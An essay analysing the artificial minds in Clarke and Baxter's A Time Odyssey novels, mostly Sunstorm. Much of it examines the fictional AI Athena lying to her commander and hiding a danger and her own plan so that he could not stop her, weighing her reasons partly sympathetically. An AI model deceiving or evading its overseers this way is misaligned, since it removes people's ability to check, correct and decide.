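# The artificial intelligences in Clarke and Baxter's A Time Odyssey trilogy

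## The three novels, and the machines people live with in them

*A Time Odyssey*, by the British writers Arthur C. Clarke and Stephen Baxter, consists of three science fiction novels, *Time's Eye*, *Sunstorm* and *Firstborn*. Clarke had introduced fiction's best-known dangerous computer, HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968. The trilogy's own artificial minds have names from ancient Greece. Aristotle talks daily with everyone on Earth, his simpler copy Thales runs the settlements on the Moon, and Athena is the mind of a giant shield in space. They live with humanity and help it survive an alien attack, mostly in *Sunstorm*.

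Catalogues disagree about when the books came out. Kirkus Reviews' *TIME'S EYE* lists an American hardcover of *Time's Eye* on 1 January 2004, and the British copyright page, transcribed in Author Wars' *Time's Eye*, also gives 2004. But the ebook came out on 16 December 2003, according to Penguin Random House's *Time's Eye*, so dating the novel to 2003 is defensible. *Sunstorm* followed in March 2005. Some listings date *Firstborn* to 26 December 2007, while *The Works of Stephen Baxter*, the book list on Baxter's official website, gives March 2008 for the American edition. Around the time *Sunstorm* appeared, Clarke and Baxter had a contract for only two books, as Baxter explained in Penguin Random House's *An interview with Stephen Baxter, co-author of SUNSTORM*, and Publishers Weekly's *SUNSTORM* called that novel the "second and final" one.

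In his introduction to *Time's Eye*, Clarke wrote that the story was neither a prequel nor a sequel to *2001*. He coined the word "orthoquel" for it, because in relativity time lies at right angles to space. Both series begin with ancient aliens who take an interest in apes. The aliens in *2001* help the apes along, but those in the trilogy have decided from the outset to eliminate humanity, as the critic David Langford puts it in *Random Reading 10*.

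The last part of *Time's Eye* explains why the Firstborn destroy other civilisations. The Firstborn arose early in the universe's history, around a powerful star that soon burned out. They took its death as the first sign of the heat death of the universe, the state in which no usable energy remains anywhere. Every civilisation that spreads among the stars brings that end closer, so the Firstborn destroy young ones before they can consume much energy. They do so with some regret. Baxter told Penguin Random House that in the first novel they are "regretfully inspecting our history, just before they torch it".

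The inspection takes place on Mir, a patchwork copy of Earth in another universe that the Firstborn assembled from pieces of about two million years of history. Bisesa Dutt, a British lieutenant serving with the United Nations in 2037, crashes there in a helicopter and finds Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan marching towards the same battle. After five years on Mir, she arrives home in London the day after she left.

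*Sunstorm* opens on that morning, 9 June 2037. Within hours a surge from the sun knocks out electronics worldwide, and scientists find that a much bigger eruption would sterilise the planet on 20 April 2042. The Firstborn caused this eruption by dropping a Jupiter-sized body into the sun some two thousand years earlier. Humanity builds a shield, a disc about 13,000 kilometres wide, slightly wider than Earth, at the point between Earth and the sun where an object can keep pace with Earth. The shield's AI, Athena, hides part of the danger from the people she serves. Earth survives with heavy losses. In *Firstborn*, twenty-seven years later, the aliens send a "quantum bomb" that no human weapon can stop, and Bisesa goes to Mars and then back to Mir in search of help, according to Penguin Random House's *A Time Odyssey Series*.

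### Who wrote what

Whether we can infer Clarke's view of machines from Aristotle and Athena depends on how much of the trilogy he wrote. In interviews, Clarke and Baxter talked about how they kept in touch but said very little about who drafted which chapter.

Clarke told The A.V. Club, in the interview *Arthur C. Clarke*, that he was "not quite sure" how *Time's Eye* had begun. He guessed that his "killer agent" had arranged it and could not remember whether he and Baxter had had any contact before, though they had published a novel together, *The Light of Other Days*, in 2000. He was in his late eighties and already busy with another book, so his memory is weak evidence of how *Time's Eye* began.

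Baxter told James Palmer that Clarke had kindly supplied quotes for some of Baxter's early novels, that Baxter then interviewed him for a magazine, and that a short story Baxter conceived as a sequel to an early Clarke work ended up in *Playboy*. In the late 1990s, Baxter said in Lightspeed's *Stephen Baxter* (2016), Clarke had an idea for a book but was in poor health, and looked around for collaborators. Baxter wrote in a 2008 tribute on his official website that post-polio syndrome meant Clarke "did not always have the strength to fulfil his ideas alone". Clarke lived in Sri Lanka, and the two never met face to face while working together. They used email and the telephone, and Clarke sometimes rang at five in the morning British time.

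That arrangement was looser than the one Baxter had with Terry Pratchett on the *Long Earth* novels. In SFFWorld's *Stephen Baxter Interview*, he said he and Pratchett swapped ideas for six months, each took a strand of the story, and then went through the joined draft together line by line. Asked about Clarke in the same interview, he mentioned distance, age and enthusiasm.

The closest account of how Clarke and Baxter divided the work concerns an earlier novel, *The Light of Other Days*. In *that new Clarke novel*, a mailing-list post, Broderick (2000) quoted a CNN report that Clarke had emailed Baxter a four-page outline, that Baxter "took the first stab at writing it", and that Clarke "played helper". Broderick himself guessed that it was a Baxter book with Clarke's name added. If the trilogy came about in the same way, the premise is Clarke's and the sentences are mostly Baxter's. The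 books read that way to Langford, who detects no stylistic input from Clarke but finds them true to Clarke's themes. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke, Arthur C* puts "collaborator" in quotation marks when applying it to Baxter.

Baxter traced the trilogy's misbehaving sun back through Clarke's fiction to the 1946 story "Rescue Party". The machines' origins are harder to trace. Talking to Lightspeed about a Clarke story of 1971, Baxter remarked that Clarke had imagined computers as mainframes with personalities and had not really foreseen the internet, with its many dumb machines joined into one smart network. Aristotle is such a network with a personality added, which suggests that Baxter invented it. But in Clarke's 1960s short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone system wakes up and starts acting for itself. And when an interviewer contrasted the trilogy's "noble" machines with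 HAL, Baxter said that sympathetic or unsympathetic AIs were an obvious legacy of the original *Odyssey*, and called his own HAL's "remote cousins". It seems fair to read the machines as a joint creation in Baxter's words, so it would be rash to quote them as Clarke's last opinion on artificial minds.

### Aristotle, and a phone without a network

Chapter 4 of *Sunstorm* describes Aristotle as "an intelligence emergent from a hundred billion Earth-side computers". "Emergent" here means that he arose from the workings of the whole network, as a mind arises from brain cells that cannot think individually. The number may be a hint at this comparison, since a hundred billion was the usual estimate for the neurons in a human brain when the book came out. Aristotle's distant ancestors are search engines, but he has grown into a constant companion to humankind.

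Aristotle first appears in chapter 1 of *Sunstorm*, which is part of the extract on the novel's Worlds Without End page. Bisesa has just materialised in her London bedroom, filthy and in military boots, after five years on another world. Aristotle wishes her good morning, tells her breakfast is waiting and starts on the headlines. She tells him to shut up, and he replies, "Of course." When she asks for the date, he says "Tuesday", and she has to ask again. She says she ought to be in Afghanistan. Aristotle coughs, says he has grown used to her sudden changes of plan, and is starting to reminisce when her daughter walks in.

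In this short scene, Aristotle teases Bisesa a little, having known her for years. He coughs politely, though he can have no physical need to, and takes no offence when told to be quiet. He also shows no sign of grasping what has happened to her. By every clock on Earth she has been gone a day, and Aristotle, who knows everybody, treats her return as one more change of schedule. The scene also contains a joke that the novel doesn't explain, which depends on the historical Aristotle having been Alexander the Great's tutor. Just before Aristotle speaks, Bisesa has been staring at a computer-generated pop singer on the wall and exclaiming that he looks like Alexander, whom she knew on Mir.

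In chapter 3 Aristotle also connects telephone calls. Alarm calls and phone lines are humble jobs for a being whose powers, as Bisesa reflects in chapter 34, go far beyond any human's. The sunstorm is approaching by then, and she thinks that he is in danger too. He lives in the planet's computers, so he has good reason to fear the sun after what the first surge did to electronics in 2037. People in the novel have let an intelligence greater than their own into their bedrooms. Bisesa worries about his safety, and neither chapter 1 nor chapter 34 shows her afraid of him.

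The alarm-call chapter is also the last chapter of *Time's Eye*. Aristotle could hardly appear earlier in the novel, because he depends on Earth's networks and Mir has none. Cosmonauts who survey Mir from orbit find almost no trace of industry and, apart from the travellers' own radios, only one signal, from a beacon in Babylon. Any earlier appearance would have to fall in the few scenes set on Earth or in orbit around it before the travellers lose contact. Random House Books' *Time's Eye* reprints the start of one of these, Bisesa's helicopter flight, and he does not appear in it. On Mir, characters could mention him only as someone left behind, though Alexander's officers could use the same name for the philosopher.

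The main artificial mind of *Time's Eye* is therefore much smaller: the talking phone that Bisesa carries. Baxter counted "the phones of *Time's Eye*" among HAL's relatives, alongside the "global minds" of *Sunstorm*. The difference in scale suits the two stories. On Earth in 2037, everyone shares one enormous artificial companion, and a handheld device is a way of reaching him. On Mir, the phone has only its own resources, in a world of cavalry, Victorian rifles and the silent Eyes of the Firstborn. Langford noted how little high technology the first novel's modern characters can bring to the fight.

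### Thales on the Moon

Distance cuts people off from Aristotle in *Sunstorm* too, though less completely. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a radio signal would take more than two and a half seconds to reach Earth and return, even if Aristotle replied at once. That delay is merely awkward in conversation, but it can make a fault fatal in a dome surrounded by vacuum, where the machine looks after the airlocks and the air. Chapter 4 gives this as the reason the lunar settlements have their own AI, Thales, which is a simpler copy of Aristotle.

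His closest companion is Mikhail Martynov, a Russian solar astronomer who lives alone at a space weather station in Shackleton, a crater at the lunar south pole. Worlds Without End also reprints chapter 2, in which the two start their day. Thales gives a wake-up call and repeats it every fifteen seconds with the time corrected, though Mikhail is already out of bed. Mikhail checks his smart suit by hand and climbs to a peak where the sun never sets. There he feels that something is wrong but cannot say what, and he sees no disturbance on the solar monitors.

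Mikhail asks Thales to show him the sun, and a dark patch appears near the centre of the disk. He takes it for catalogued region 12687. Thales replies that 12687 is subsiding and lies farther west, and that the new region "has no number. It is too new." Such regions usually take days to form, and astronomers can often detect the large ones while they are still on the far side of the sun. The patch is the first sign of the eruption that will reach Earth later that day.

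Thales then says he has noticed Mikhail's unusual tone of voice, and asks whether he suspected the region was there before he called for the display. Mikhail says that one gets an instinct for these things. Thales remarks that the human sensorium, or system of senses, remains a mystery. Mikhail agrees, and a moment later asks him to make sure there is enough hot water for a visitor's shower.

The narrator calls Thales's question a "show of curiosity", which could mean that Thales displays curiosity he feels or that he only puts on a display. Mikhail, who has spent a great deal of time alone with him, thinks nothing of it. The text also leaves open whether Thales had noticed the new region before Mikhail asked. He may have noticed it and kept it to himself until then, though this is a guess from a gap in the dialogue. Even if he did, Mikhail was on his morning walk, and Thales may simply have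 been waiting for the working day to begin. In the scene, Mikhail senses trouble first, and Thales then tells him exactly what he is looking at. Thales is the one who takes an interest in this difference between their abilities.

### Legal Person (Nonhuman)

In *Sunstorm* these companions also have a legal status, Legal Person (Nonhuman), which gives an artificial mind the same rights as a human being. Aristotle and Thales had to demonstrate their personhood, but Athena was a legal person from the moment the shield's builders switched her on in January 2042 (chapter 32).

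Nobody had planned for Aristotle, so the law had no category for him and he had to prove that he deserved rights. It is more surprising that Thales had to make a case as well, since he is a copy of Aristotle, whose case might be expected to cover them both. The law in the novel seems to treat a copy as a new person, which matters more once copies of these minds leave for the stars. By 2042 people have stopped asking for proof. Athena receives full rights, much as a human baby does, before she has said or done anything that could count as evidence for or against her.

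A reader can take this as moral progress or as a large gamble on a mind no one has met yet. The gamble looks reasonable to the people taking it because two such minds have already behaved well for years in the novel. But those two may be the wrong precedent. Aristotle grew out of a network that served everybody, and Thales was copied from him, whereas Athena has a single job from the start.

The work these persons do also seems at odds with their equal rights. Aristotle stays quiet when Bisesa snaps at him, and Thales sees to the shower. The question of whether either could refuse, or would ever want to, does not come up in the domestic scenes. It is harder to avoid with Athena, because her makers recognise her as a person with the same right to life as their own after they have already built her into the one structure meant to stand between the Earth and the sunstorm.

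## Athena hides a danger and gives her life

In chapter 32 of *Sunstorm*, Siobhan McGorran switches Athena on from the *Aurora 2*, the old Mars ship at the centre of the shield. Siobhan is Britain's Astronomer Royal and the main link between the shield and the governments on Earth. When she presses a touch pad, ripples of rocket fire spread across the shield before Athena greets the crew. Siobhan has just called the switch-on a birth. Athena's mind arises from billions of small electronic components that people have grown at home, in gardens and window boxes. Siobhan says that Athena therefore owes her existence to everyone, and that "it is a debt she must pay back". Athena repays it about three months later by giving her life.

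### Turning the shield

For years the builders have kept the shield edge-on to the sun so that crops on Earth still get light. Before the sunstorm it must turn to face the sun, and chapter 35 explains why this is hard. The shield is made of glass splinters and foam, and a person could put a fist through it without noticing. If the *Aurora 2* fired its engines, the ship would tear itself out of the web. Too much pressure at any one spot would rip the disc instead of tilting it. The gentle outward pull of the shield's spin keeps it from collapsing, but the spin also makes it resist tilting, as a gyroscope does.

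The push therefore has to be very soft and come from all over the disc at once, and the right pattern changes from moment to moment as the disc moves. Only Athena can calculate it. The shield is in effect her body, with its tiny thrusters as muscles. She fires them in waves, day and night, for months, and the narrator calls the job no more than a vigorous mental workout for her.

Athena finishes on 19 April, the day before the storm. Her commander, the American colonel Bud Tooke, is relieved but uneasy. She asks him what he is thinking, whether they did well, and whether he is proud of her. He says she knows he is. "But I like to hear you say it," she replies. He tells her he is proud of her and holds his breath.

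Bud finds Aristotle grave and Thales blunt, but Athena jokes and flirts, and at times her state of mind seems to depend on his praise. Siobhan thinks he is applying old ideas about women to a female voice. She may be partly right, but he has a better reason to worry, because he once had the distinct impression that Athena was lying to him, which would go against all her programming. When he challenged her, she denied it, and every diagnostic check found nothing wrong.

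Bud reasons that a clear reading might only mean the flaw is too deep for the checks to find. It might also mean that nothing in Athena is broken, and that she is behaving as a mind with her duties and knowledge would. Either way he can do nothing, because no one else can hold the shield in place. He decides that she can be "nutty as a fruitcake" as long as she does her job.

### What the three minds knew

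The reader learns in chapter 37, before Bud does, that Athena has been hiding something. Copies of Aristotle, Thales and Athena wake inside a bomb that is about to broadcast them to the stars, and they talk for less than a second. Athena's copy says she is healthy, "Especially as I no longer have to lie to Colonel Tooke." The narrator explains that all three minds have seen implications of the sunstorm that escaped even Eugene Mangles, the young physicist whose model of the sun predicted the storm. The chapter does not say what these implications are. Aristotle tells Athena that her knowledge "could only have harmed them" and that she was "right to stay silent".

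The speakers are copies, but they remember what their originals knew, so the Aristotle whom everyone on Earth talks to is very probably keeping the secret too. This changes how a conversation in chapter 34, on the eve of the storm, reads. Bisesa tells Aristotle that even now it doesn't seem real, and he replies, "I understand." She reflects that he must understand what is coming far better than she does, but she doesn't know about the secret. On the Moon, Eugene and Mikhail spend the storm worrying that the sun's gamma rays are drifting above their forecast, and Eugene wishes he had time to go over his analysis again. Nobody in the scene thinks of asking Thales, who runs the base.

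As far as the novel shows, nobody asks Aristotle or Thales about a second danger, so they can keep the secret by not mentioning it. But Bud asks Athena whether she is lying, and she has to give him a false answer.

### The day of the storm

Once the storm breaks, Athena is an excellent colleague. In chapter 43 she guides Bud from hole to hole in the burning shield by sector and panel number. Sunlight presses on the shield more unevenly than Eugene predicted, so she works her thrusters for hours to hold position. Every circuit that fails hurts her a little. When Bud asks, she tells him that workers who have been outside since the start have taken 300 rem of radiation, a dose he knows will kill about a fifth of them. His own dose is 170. In the early evening Aristotle breaks down as Earth's networks fail, and Athena and Thales take over the planet's systems, as world leaders had agreed beforehand.

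The novel doesn't address whether Athena foresaw the radiation that is killing the shield's crew. They are dying from a surge of gamma rays and X-rays that Eugene's model did not predict, and Mikhail later says the extra gamma rays may have been an early sign of the particle storm. Athena's models were better than Eugene's. If they predicted the surge as well, her silence led to deaths on the shield, because Bud could have used the warning to plan shorter shifts or heavier shielding. By the end of the day, a quarter of the people there are dead. If her models missed the surge, she could see less of the future than she suggests when she tells the scientists, "I am rather bright, you know."

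### "I've known since January"

That night the sunstorm is over and people are digging in the rubble for survivors. In chapter 47 Mikhail and Eugene call from the Moon to warn that the sun has thrown out a cloud of charged particles more than a million kilometres across, which will reach Earth in an hour or less. The sun throws out clouds like this many times in a normal year. Earth's magnetic field trapped most of the one that struck in June 2037, but the particles in this one have enough energy to pass through both the field and the atmosphere. They would smash the proteins and DNA of everything alive, kill many people at once, and leave the air full of radioactive carbon that would get into food. The shield was designed to stop light and offers no protection against them.

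Bud asks what options they have. Mikhail shakes his head and Eugene looks away. "I have one," says Athena.

Athena has already warned the leaders of Eurasia, America and China. She began while the sunstorm was still raging, and says she did not tell Bud because he was "rather busy". Mikhail realizes she must have sent the warnings before he and Eugene reported anything. Bud asks how long she has known, and she says since January. When he asks why she told no one, she sighs, as if he were being silly, and asks what good it would have done.

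Athena gradually explains why she hid the danger. By January the shield was almost finished, and there was no time for the completely different design needed to stop the particles. People might have given up on the shield if they had heard that they had built the wrong thing. The particles would also matter only if the shield first saved people from the light, and nobody could be sure it would until the day itself. Mikhail then asks why she also hid the remedy, which will kill her, and she answers that Bud might have stopped her.

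### A hole in the cloud

Athena's plan extends a technique that engineers in *Sunstorm* have used since 2015. The Van Allen belts are regions around the Earth where the planet's magnetic field traps charged particles from the sun. These particles wear out the electronics of any satellite that passes through. Very low frequency radio waves can push the particles out of the belts and into the upper atmosphere near the magnetic poles. A group of satellites transmits these waves after bad solar storms, and did so after a nuclear explosion destroyed Lahore in 2020. Only a few watts from each satellite can halve the time an electron stays in the belts.

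The shield is full of electronic components, and Athena can make them act as one antenna. Mikhail reckons that she could produce waves as long as the shield is wide, which is 13,000 kilometres, at a frequency of about 23 waves a second. She cannot reach the whole cloud, but she can push particles aside to open a hole the size of the Earth.

The cloud is a much harder target than the belts, because a trapped electron passes through the satellites' radio waves again and again, whereas each particle in the storm goes by once, at great speed. But distance helps Athena. The shield hangs about four times as far from Earth as the Moon does, so even a particle aimed at the middle of the planet will miss if its path bends by about a quarter of a degree. Mikhail checks his numbers and decides the result will be imperfect but pretty good.

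The components were never meant to carry so much power, and they will burn out. The plan can work because the cloud is thin and will pass before the whole shield fails. Athena's mind runs on the same components, so she will die first. She has already sent instructions to the local processors across the disc, which will keep working without her for a few more minutes.

### Twenty-eight minutes

Bud tells Athena that he would never stop her doing her duty. Mikhail reminds her of the copy on its way to the stars, and she answers that the copy isn't her. She asks Bud whether she is one of the team now, and he says she always has been. When he asks whether there is anything she wants, she pauses for more than a second, a very long time for her, and asks him to talk about himself. He says she knows most of it already. "Tell me anyhow," she says. He starts with the farm where he was born, and the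 chapter ends by describing these twenty-eight minutes as the longest of his life.

The novel doesn't describe her death. Chapter 48 moves to the bank of the Thames, where Bisesa and her daughter Myra see a faint blue glow above the ruined London Dome. Myra recognises it as the light that fast charged particles give off as they pass through air, which means some of the storm is getting through, as Mikhail expected. Five years later, nine-tenths of humanity is alive, and the main characters meet again at the opening of a space elevator. Siobhan asks Bisesa whether she ever misses Aristotle. Nobody at the party mentions Athena by name, though Bud is there.

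### Was she right to keep quiet?

Nobody in the novel examines Athena's reasons one by one, perhaps because she gives them with only minutes left. Some are much more convincing than others.

Athena is surely right that nobody could have redesigned the shield, because in September 2041 the builders were already badly behind schedule on the existing design. But people could have used a warning in other ways. Rockets were flying to the shield constantly, and some could have carried stronger transmitters or parts able to withstand the overload. Mikhail and Eugene already knew how to drain the belts and understood her plan within a couple of minutes, so with three months they might have found a version that she survived. Governments could have told people to stay deep underground for several hours after the sunstorm seemed to be over. As it is, Athena's late warning to the world's leaders has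 not reached the people by the river, and Bisesa and Myra are sitting in the open air drinking soup when the particles arrive.

Langford's review suggests that Athena hid the danger for fear that people would despair, and this reading has some support. When Bud hears about the cloud, he briefly thinks that his crew might as well have stayed at home and waited for the sun to burn them. But by January 2042 the shield project had already survived serious setbacks. A terrorist had murdered the European prime minister who championed it. Her party then lost an election to opponents who had campaigned vaguely against the shield, but once in office they were unwilling to risk being the ones who scrapped it. On the last evening, Siobhan observes that most people have kept working and behaving decently almost to the end. Fear of mass despair is also no reason to keep the truth from Bud or a handful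 of scientists.

Those scientists could have kept a secret, because they were already keeping one. By 2041 they and their governments knew that someone had deliberately aimed a planet at the sun, and they had not told the public. In chapter 28 Siobhan argues that the news would only cause panic and would change nothing. Bisesa disagrees, because she thinks people "have a right to know" and would be angry rather than overawed. Athena's reasoning is much like Siobhan's, so Bisesa's objection applies to it just as well.

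The particles mattered only if the shield worked, but that is a weak reason for silence, because people often prepare for a second problem before they have solved the first. Governments in the novel stored food for the months after the sunstorm without knowing whether anyone would be left to eat it.

Athena was also relying on a forecast that no human had checked. Eugene might have struggled to confirm it, because his model broke down just where hers carried on. But he and Mikhail were the best people in the world to try, and she could have shown them her working. Aristotle and Thales had seen the danger too, which is some reassurance, but no human had checked their work either. Her forecast turned out to be right, but nobody could have known that in January. If she had made an error in the forecast or the plan, her secrecy would have kept anyone from catching it.

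Athena's fear that Bud might stop her differs from her other reasons, which concern how the news would affect the people who heard it. Those reasons no longer apply by the evening of the storm, because the shield has been built and has done its work. Her fear of being stopped lasts until the final hour, and it explains why she told three governments before she told Bud, even though she talks to him all day. Bud had the authority to make the decision, and she wanted to prevent him from making it.

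This is hard to condemn because she expected Bud to misuse that authority out of love. "Here in space, I'm your family," she tells him. The narrator treats this as a naive idea of what she means to him, but her fear was reasonable. Hours before the switch-on, Siobhan had learned that Bud was skimming money from the shield's budget to buy his son a place in a bunker. Siobhan later broke the rules herself to get her mother and daughter into a mine. The law also protected Athena, which did not help her, since it obliged people to make every effort to save a legal person's life. Still, the bunker place took almost nothing from the shield, whereas sparing Athena would have meant losing the Earth, and it is hard to believe that Bud would have chosen her. By the time he heard of the plan, it was too late to choose.

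In chapter 47, Bud privately passes judgement on Athena. He thinks that AIs are "sometimes rather primitive ethically", and that she has gone through a moral maze like an elephant through a flower bed. He also thinks that she was "forced to lie", and the narrator uses nearly the same words in chapter 37, in a passage that doesn't involve Bud. These two verdicts are hard to reconcile, because if she was forced, her ethics had little to do with what she did. Her youth doesn't explain it either, since Aristotle, the oldest and most experienced of the three AIs, thought she was right. And if her reasoning was primitive, so was Siobhan's reasoning about the Firstborn.

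Bud's best criticism is that Athena should have talked to him. They spoke daily for three months, and she need not have told anyone else. But Bud also keeps the truth from her so that she can get on with her job, as she did with him. He thinks she is mistaken about what she means to him, but decides that this isn't the time to say so. He tells her she did nothing wrong, while worrying about the "fragile equilibrium" of the mind that everyone's survival now depends on.

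## Copies sent to the stars, and Athena's return in Firstborn

Athena dies at the end of the sunstorm, but a copy of her returns in *Firstborn* to help save Earth a second time. The copy had left the solar system in a pulse of radio waves on the eve of the storm. She was sent partly because the legal and moral duty to save the lives of Legal Persons also covered the three machines, as chapter 37 of *Sunstorm* explains, and they had nowhere to hide.

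This concern for other minds had already appeared in chapter 42, where a troop of chimpanzees sits out the solar storm under a silvered dome in the Congo. Humans had earlier reclassified chimpanzees into their own genus, *Homo*, which protected them from poachers and now gives them shelter. An ageing male called One-eye notices only that the light is strange and that a younger rival is overstepping his rank. The evening before, people without shelter had been fighting at the gates of the London Dome. But a dome cannot protect Aristotle, whose mind is spread across computers all over the planet.

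### A bomb with passengers

The solution was the Extirpator, a gigaton nuclear bomb in a shell of spines that made it look like a sea urchin. Weapons laboratories had designed it before 2020 to knock out missiles across half the planet. In the microseconds before the explosion vaporised it, each spine would act as a laser and fire a beam of X-rays at the missiles. The narrator calls the idea insane. In calmer times, scientists took a prototype out of storage, changed the lasers to emit radio waves, and sent it to a point between Earth and Mars to use as a radar that would light up the entire solar system with one flash.

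As the sunstorm approached, they brought the experiment forward and packed information into the flash. Most of it was "Earthmail", a library about the Earth, its living things and human art and science. The rest was copies of Aristotle, Thales and Athena. Some people, including Bisesa, doubted that it was wise to announce humanity's presence to the universe, but they lost the argument. Their warning came too late anyway, because the Firstborn were already watching. When astronomers went through the echoes, they found two Eyes, the silver spheres of the Firstborn, hidden among the asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit.

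The pulse seems too short to have carried the message. The novel describes it as a shell of microwaves only metres thick. Even a shell ten metres thick would pass a listener in about 33 billionths of a second, enough time for about ten thousand waves at the top of the microwave range. That is too few to carry a short novel, and the message had to contain three minds and a library.

Somebody could presumably have saved them more simply by storing copies on the Moon, since all three copies run inside the memory of a bomb. The Moon's near side was about the safest place in the inner solar system that day, with three thousand kilometres of rock between its bases and the sun. A copy of Athena kept there could have been running again within a week. The novel doesn't explain why nobody did this. Perhaps a mind like Aristotle's can run on a small machine for a second but needs a planet's worth of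 computers to live a normal life. However, Earth had computers again five years later, and he was still gone.

### "And therefore I am her"

The copies wake ten million kilometres from Earth, less than a second before the bomb goes off. A radio signal takes about 33 seconds to cover that distance, so they cannot consult their originals. Athena speaks first, saying that she is identical to the Athena on the shield down to the last bit, "And therefore I am her. Yet I am not." Thales sees no mystery in this and tells her that she was an identical twin at the moment of copying, and that the two have been diverging since.

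In the first half of her remark, Athena treats a person as a pattern of information, so any exact copy of the pattern is that person. But there are now two Athenas, one in a bomb and one on a shield, and they cannot be the same individual. Thales's comparison supports a stronger conclusion than he draws. Identical twins are two people from the beginning, however alike they are, so if the copy is a twin, she was never the original, even before their experiences diverged.

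The original agrees with this stricter view. About a day later, in chapter 47, Mikhail says that she might live forever through the copy, and she corrects him: "It might." She calls the copy "it", although the copy had called the original "her". For her, Athena is the mind running on this particular shield, and a copy near another star would not count as her survival once that mind stops.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a very similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine scans a man on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars, but it damages his heart, so he will die within days while the replica lives on. Parfit argued that whether the replica is the same man matters much less than people suppose, and that dying in this way is about as good as ordinary survival because the man's memories, character and plans will continue. Mikhail offers Athena roughly the same comfort.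 Because she rejects it, she believes she is giving up everything rather than little more than a day of memories.

But that day matters to her. The copy in the bomb says rather desolately that she wanted Bud's respect, and Aristotle tells her it is a mistake to get too close to an individual. She leaves for the stars without hearing Bud call her one of the team.

If the original is right about copies, the broadcast did not do what the law required. The law's earlier treatment of Thales as somebody new supports this conclusion, since sending a new person to the stars does not keep the old one alive. The narrator is more hopeful, and speaks of a remote chance that the three "identities" could one day be revived.

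The copies are still afraid. When Athena says she thinks she is scared, Aristotle assures her that there will be no pain, and that if they are never revived they will know nothing about it. The argument comes from Epicurus. When Athena asks whether he is scared too, Aristotle says, "Of course I am."

### The minds that stayed

The original Aristotle lasts about fourteen hours into the storm. In chapter 41, early in the morning, he tells Siobhan that he feels "a little odd" but that engineers built his networks to withstand attacks. By chapter 44 he is telling the operations room in London that the storm is an extinction event for machines too. When Siobhan asks in a whisper how it feels, he replies that he is losing himself bit by bit, but has reached the point of forgetting what he has lost.

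Aristotle's end is hard to reconcile with the copy's idea of identity. If being Athena means matching her down to the last bit, then Aristotle stopped being Aristotle when the first computers failed that morning. But the people in the room plainly still think of him as Aristotle hours later, when he apologises for leaving them and they say goodbye to him as an old friend.

Handing his work to Thales and Athena is dangerous because nobody has been able to rehearse it. Both are far enough away that their signals arrive with a noticeable delay, and if they crash too, everything will be lost. The lights flicker and the air pumps seem to falter briefly. Then Thales says, "All is well," and the room bursts into applause.

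After Athena's death that night, Thales is the only one of the three left (chapter 49). Five years later Thales, who began as a simplified copy, is in overall charge of rebuilding the Earth's ecology, which involves working out who eats whom in food webs too complicated for any human mathematician. Siobhan finds him tiresome because he keeps stating the obvious, but Bisesa trusts that the living world he is making will last. His role by 2069, when *Firstborn* takes place, is uncertain, as accounts of that novel describe Athena's part in some detail but leave him out.

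### Somebody else's computer

The copies wake again in chapter 51, the last of *Sunstorm*. A network of frosted antennas picks up their signal on a frozen world in a system of three stars. The data then sort themselves out and start their own programs. One voice observes that they are conscious again, another shouts "Whoopee!", and a third says that somebody is watching them. The narrator doesn't name the three speakers, but it is clear who they are.

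Humanity had sent the signal to preserve its own Legal Persons, and had designed it to start itself up on whatever machine received it. The narrator compares it to the computer viruses from which it is distantly descended. The comparison is apt, since the three minds are running on someone else's equipment without permission.

The stranger is friendly. It is the last inhabitant of a world that the Firstborn have also almost sterilised, and it helps the copies find out what happened at home. The radio flash left only hours before the sunstorm began, so news of the storm and of Earth's survival would have arrived little more than a day after the copies did. Their host then transmits Athena back to Earth. The round trip takes place between 2042 and 2069, so the planet is at most about thirteen light years away.

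The Athena who arrives is therefore at least a copy of a copy of the mind on the shield. She remembers lying to Bud but has no memory of the storm or of dying to stop the particles. Another Athena may still be on the frozen planet, because transmitting a copy does not require erasing its source.

### The Q-bomb

The Firstborn have meanwhile sent a more direct weapon, the quantum bomb, or Q-bomb. It swallows matter into a small pocket universe, which then tears itself apart. According to Langford, bullets, fusion warheads and collisions with asteroids that people have steered into its path all fail to stop it on its way in from Jupiter. Athena's plan gives the bomb a different target.

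The plan depends on an Eye that scientists have found at the north pole of Mars. Intelligent Martians caught it in a trap made of gravity before the Firstborn exterminated them. Mir's universe contains a second Mars, with oceans and a single living Martian, who has a trapped Eye of her own. Athena suspects that all the Eyes are connected. If the Martian crushes hers, the Q-bomb should turn away from Earth and towards the matching Eye on our universe's Mars.

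Somebody first has to contact the Martian. Bisesa has already fallen through the trapped Eye to Mir. There she has escaped from Alexander the Great's Babylon after a failed attempt on his life and travelled to a nineteenth-century Chicago half buried in ice. Athena explains the plan to Bisesa's daughter Myra and to the researchers at the Martian pole, and Myra gets a message through to her mother that describes a pattern of geometrical shapes the Martian should recognise. Thomas Edison, one of the people stranded in Chicago, suggests cutting the shapes into the ice cap as enormous trenches, filling them with oil and lighting it. The last Martian sees the burning pattern from her own north pole and changes the trap so that it crushes the Eye. The Q-bomb swerves and hits our Mars, which slowly begins to leave the universe.

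Bisesa's old phone returns in *Firstborn*. In chapter 42 of *Sunstorm* she missed it and thought it was lost forever on Mir. It starts ringing on Mir while a young astronomer is studying the ocean-covered Mars, and it travels with Bisesa from Babylon. On the way it works out that the universe containing Mir is decaying and has only about 500 years left. The people digging trenches to save Earth therefore live in a doomed universe themselves, and neither Mir nor its Mars can be a lasting refuge.

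Langford finds the Q-bomb hard to distinguish from magic, and complains that it goes away once somebody addresses the right incantation to the right god. He is right that the plan requires a lot of trust. In *Sunstorm* a physicist could check Athena's method in a couple of minutes because engineers had used it for decades, but in *Firstborn* she is guessing about a technology that nobody understands. Langford also calls the solution a "Get Out of Doomsday Free card", which overlooks the loss of a planet.

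### Who agreed to lose Mars

Athena is more open about this plan than she was about her plan in 2042. She tells Myra and the scientists about it before anyone acts, and they are on Mars, the planet it will destroy. She may have had little choice. On the shield she could act alone, but now she needs Myra to pass on the message, a city to dig the trenches and a Martian to work the trap. Her openness is therefore weak evidence that she has changed her mind about keeping secrets. It is also unclear whether she told them from the start that success would destroy Mars or let them discover this later.

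It is equally unclear whether the other settlers on Mars had any say in the exchange, whether anyone objected to it, and whether the World Space Council, which organises Earth's defence, approved it. Langford's review doesn't discuss this. The closest thing to consent in the known plot is Myra's decision, made only for herself, to stay at the pole while Mars dissolves around her.

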